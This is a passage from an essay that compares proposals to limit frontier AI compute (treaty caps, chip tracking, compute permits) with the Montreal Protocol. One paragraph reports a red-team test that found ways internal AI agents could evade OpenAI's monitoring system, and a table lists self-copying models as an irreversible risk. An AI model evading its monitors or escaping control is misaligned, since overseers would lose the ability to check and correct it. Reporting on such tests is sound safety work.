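The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored data centre. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Sixteen unmonitored chips could therefore break the approval rule by reaching 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the absolute limit of 10²⁴.

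Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways of locating chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which they could start doing at once if governments let them in. Or a chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, but somebody who extracted the key could answer from one place while the chip worked in another.

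Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a hidden data centre could be hard to detect. Developers are also learning to train one model across many sites, so a violator might not need a large building.

Checking what a known chip is doing is harder. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun parts of that work to test the log. If the log accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little would remain for a forbidden run. But the log would have to be very accurate. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 1 percent of those hours were unaccounted for, the chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in them, more than twice the treaty's limit. The CFC producers' accounts also had an error of about 1 percent, but that error could hide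 only 1 percent more gas.

Another method is to limit the connections between chips. In training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while a model answering questions sends out only a little text. Inspectors could let groups of about 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods, but warn that most of the methods they studied still need years of development.

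The United States and China would bargain first and form an executive council, which could admit other powerful states later. The council would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure. Countries that refused would face sanctions, visa bans and a ban on buying AI chips or the equipment to make them. The chip ban would work like the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC trade with outsiders, but would matter far more to the countries it hit. The draft also allows members to disrupt a project that sanctions fail to stop. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that this might mean military force in extreme cases.

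Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty. Their proposal also depends on nearly every country joining. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Rules for five to ten companies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that national regulation can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies because almost nobody else can afford a frontier training run. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear technology has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

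In Belfield's scheme, a company would tell its government before starting a training run above a set size, for which regulators had begun to use 10²⁶ operations. Four requirements would then become stricter over time:

- Companies would submit a risk assessment before the run, and regulators might eventually have to approve it.
- They would protect the weights against theft, with help from intelligence agencies if necessary.
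- Their data centres would report how they used their chips, and auditors would check the reports.
- Independent evaluators would test the finished model, and regulators could block its release.

A company that refused would lose the right to assemble large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield would extend the same penalty to countries through an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify national regulators, and a country without a certified regulator could not import the chips.

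This penalty gives governments more power over AI developers than the EPA had over CFC makers, who could buy their raw materials from many suppliers. The penalty works only while developers need large numbers of new chips. Belfield acknowledges that much better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would greatly weaken the case for his proposals.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes allowing only one institution, an international laboratory, to build advanced AI. Governments would make cloud companies block any other training run above 10²⁴ operations. The paper cites researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute for a leading model. A single laboratory would be easy to inspect, but every company and government that gave up its own project would have to trust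 it.

Outside evaluators gained unusual access to some of the developers in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators decide what to publish, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

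The access has already exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported on a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found several ways OpenAI's internal AI agents could evade the system meant to monitor them. They also found that the system did not cover one important kind of training when the test began. OpenAI has since extended it to every training run of that kind for its most capable models.

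Supervision like this is feasible only because there are few developers. Placing six people at each of 11 developers would take 66 people, although few people have the necessary skills. But the companies chose to let the evaluators in and negotiated the terms, whereas the law required American CFC makers to file quarterly reports.

### Tradable compute permits

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a market in compute permits instead of a fixed limit on each training run. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-risk training runs in a given period and auction permits, which developers could trade. Independent evaluators would rate each developer, and a developer with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run. Christoph notes that cloud companies already meter and bill compute by the chip-hour, so regulators could measure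 it about as easily as emissions at a chimney.

Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ operations and costs $100,000. Two developers each plan a run of 10²⁷ operations, which takes 1,000 permits before any adjustment. Developer A has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 800 permits and pays $80 million. Developer B has a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 1,500 and pays $150 million. B would bring its safeguards up to A's standard if the work cost less than the $70 million it would save on permits.

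Christoph would enforce the rule with random audits and rising penalties, so that cheating costs more than complying. If auditors check one run in five, B would have an 80 percent chance of getting away with training without permits. Its fine would therefore have to exceed $600 million, on top of the $150 million it should have paid, to make cheating more expensive on average.

The small number of developers makes these audits easier but could let one developer control the permit market. The American sulfur dioxide market eventually covered more than 2,000 generating units, and no single owner could easily control the price. With only five or ten buyers, a rich developer could buy up permits to keep its rivals from training models.

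Christoph would spend some of the auction revenue on audits and evaluation in countries that lack them. This would give those countries a reason to join, much as the Multilateral Fund did for China and India. He also warns against comparing compute too closely with carbon, because "compute is not harm". A tonne of CO₂ causes the same warming whoever emits it, whereas two training runs of the same size could produce a harmless model and a dangerous one. Developers might also split a large run into several small ones to stay under the threshold.

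### What erodes the concentration

All these proposals assume that a dangerous model will need many chips. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has been falling about 13-fold a year. For some tasks it has fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

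Those figures describe the cost of using a model. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has also been falling as algorithms improve, by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ after about four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster. A treaty with a fixed compute threshold would therefore permit more capable models every year, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would then have to interview researchers as well as count chips.

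Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. In October 2026, the best of these open-weight models matched the hacking skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Limiting the leading developers would therefore delay wider access to a dangerous skill by only about half a year, unless the limit also covered companies that publish weights.

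A developer can also copy some of a rival's ability by training its own model on the rival's answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November that distillation was only one of several reasons their models had improved. Chip controls do little against distillation, because the ability spreads through ordinary use of the rival's model.

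Model weights are much harder to recall than CFCs. The amount of CFCs left in old foam falls every year as the gas leaks, but people can copy a model any number of times. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett adds that no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

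Chip manufacturing is much harder to enter than CFC production. Barnett describes it as one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed and says that new methods have taken decades to mature. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, but TSMC makes them, so their entry has not added factories to monitor. Huawei is a more important newcomer because it relies on Chinese plants, which American or Taiwanese inspectors could not enter.

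Existing chips are more of a problem. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, the total is about 20 million. The 29 percent outside the five large owners would then be 5.8 million, enough for 58 clusters of 100,000. The five companies' share has risen, but the number of chips they don't control can still grow. Barnett also worries about smuggled chips and about governments that might stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect. Chinese chemical companies similarly expanded HFC production to win larger quotas.

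Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could undo each one.

| How easily governments could reverse it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of models that can survive and copy themselves without human help |
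| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

The losses that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all concern knowledge or software, which people can copy. He thinks losses involving chips and factories are difficult but not hopeless to reverse, and that most of the political obstacles are reversible. He therefore advises governments to start tracking chips now and to keep chip production in few hands, even if they have not decided to limit AI. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. His classification is a judgement about events that mostly have not happened yet, so it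 is much less certain than the record of CFC production.

### What companies and governments would give up

CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell its customers other products instead. AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have other large sources of income, but the industry's investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. In this respect AI developers resemble oil companies, which would lose most of their value if governments stopped them from selling their main product.

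No company has a safe form of more advanced AI ready to sell in place of the dangerous kind. The closest substitute is existing AI, which the proposed treaty would let people keep using. Chip makers and cloud companies could still earn money from running it. The developers would lose the profits they expect from better models, and much of the investment depends on those expected profits.

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation. He cites Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by AI investors and executives. Fossil fuel companies used the same tactics against climate policy. But in the American elections of November 2026, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

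A limit on training could also benefit the companies already at the frontier by keeping out newcomers, much as production quotas raised the profits of Chinese HFC makers. But AI developers have less reason than DuPont had to accept a treaty to avoid stricter national rules, because the American government is trying to shield them from regulation.

Governments also have more at stake with AI than they did with CFCs, since no government thought that making fewer CFCs than its rivals would put it at a military disadvantage. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes the United States and China as competing for an advantage that the loser might never overcome. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders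 access to confidential weights and training methods.

A deal is easier to imagine because only a few states lead in AI. Two governments could settle the main terms, as with the 2014 climate announcement by Presidents Obama and Xi. But in the ozone talks each major producer could see, within a margin of error, what the others' plants were making, whereas AI models improve so quickly that a government might fear losing its lead before it could prove that the other side had cheated. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

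Britain has proposed a less demanding agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British law on AI.

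The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could cover most frontier developers with very few signatures. The announced topics do not include a cap on compute or a penalty for countries that stay out. The compact would also come before the threat of national rules, the reverse of the order in DuPont's case.

### Whether the ozone treaty is a useful guide

People who write about AI disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol is an encouraging example. In September 2024, Dlal praised it on the Effective Altruism Forum as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. One commenter replied that it was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated, had very few plants and could switch to substitutes easily. The commenter thought people often mistook it for a hopeful sign for much harder problems such as climate change and AI.

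Another reply was that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading laboratories in one country, and that governments could fairly easily pause them for a while. By late 2026 this was less true, because Chinese companies were only months behind.

The first reply overstates how easy the ozone problem was in 1986, when companies had no substitutes ready to sell. But AI has no equivalent of HFC-134a, a product that companies could identify and develop within a few years to do the same job without the danger.

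*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the risk, alternative technologies, and payments that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. It suggests copying some of these arrangements for AI, such as joint safety research and compensation for countries or companies disadvantaged by safety measures. But it warns that AI develops faster than environmental problems do, involves more varied actors, and has more immediate effects on competition.

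Supporters of an AI treaty mostly use the ozone case to show that governments have done something similar before. Baxter compares today's compute supply chain with CFC production in the 1980s because both give governments something physical to measure, and calls verification the central difficulty. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher listed the CFC ban alongside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties as precedents, but told his audience not to conclude that an AI treaty would be routine.

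*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and energy, the more popular comparison. Hatz found that even an analogy between very different cases can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing, and show which policies are unlikely to work. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could raise the same objection to an AI treaty that froze the American lead.

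Chatham House, the British think tank that published the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, recommends drafting AI agreements before governments are ready to sign them. It points out that a full draft on HFCs existed years before the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, so negotiators could act quickly when the politics changed. But that draft took seven years to become an agreement, and it amended a treaty that already had reporting rules and a fund, neither of which exists for AI.

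The ozone treaty is least helpful on how a limit on frontier AI should end. Governments could ban CFCs permanently because people eventually had other ways to keep food cold, but most proposals to limit frontier AI would lift the limit once researchers can build more capable models safely. Finke looked at nuclear, biological and environmental agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty.

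He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. A country that learned of a dangerous rival would then have time to respond. But such a short notice period could weaken the agreement, since any member could be building new data centres within months of changing its mind.
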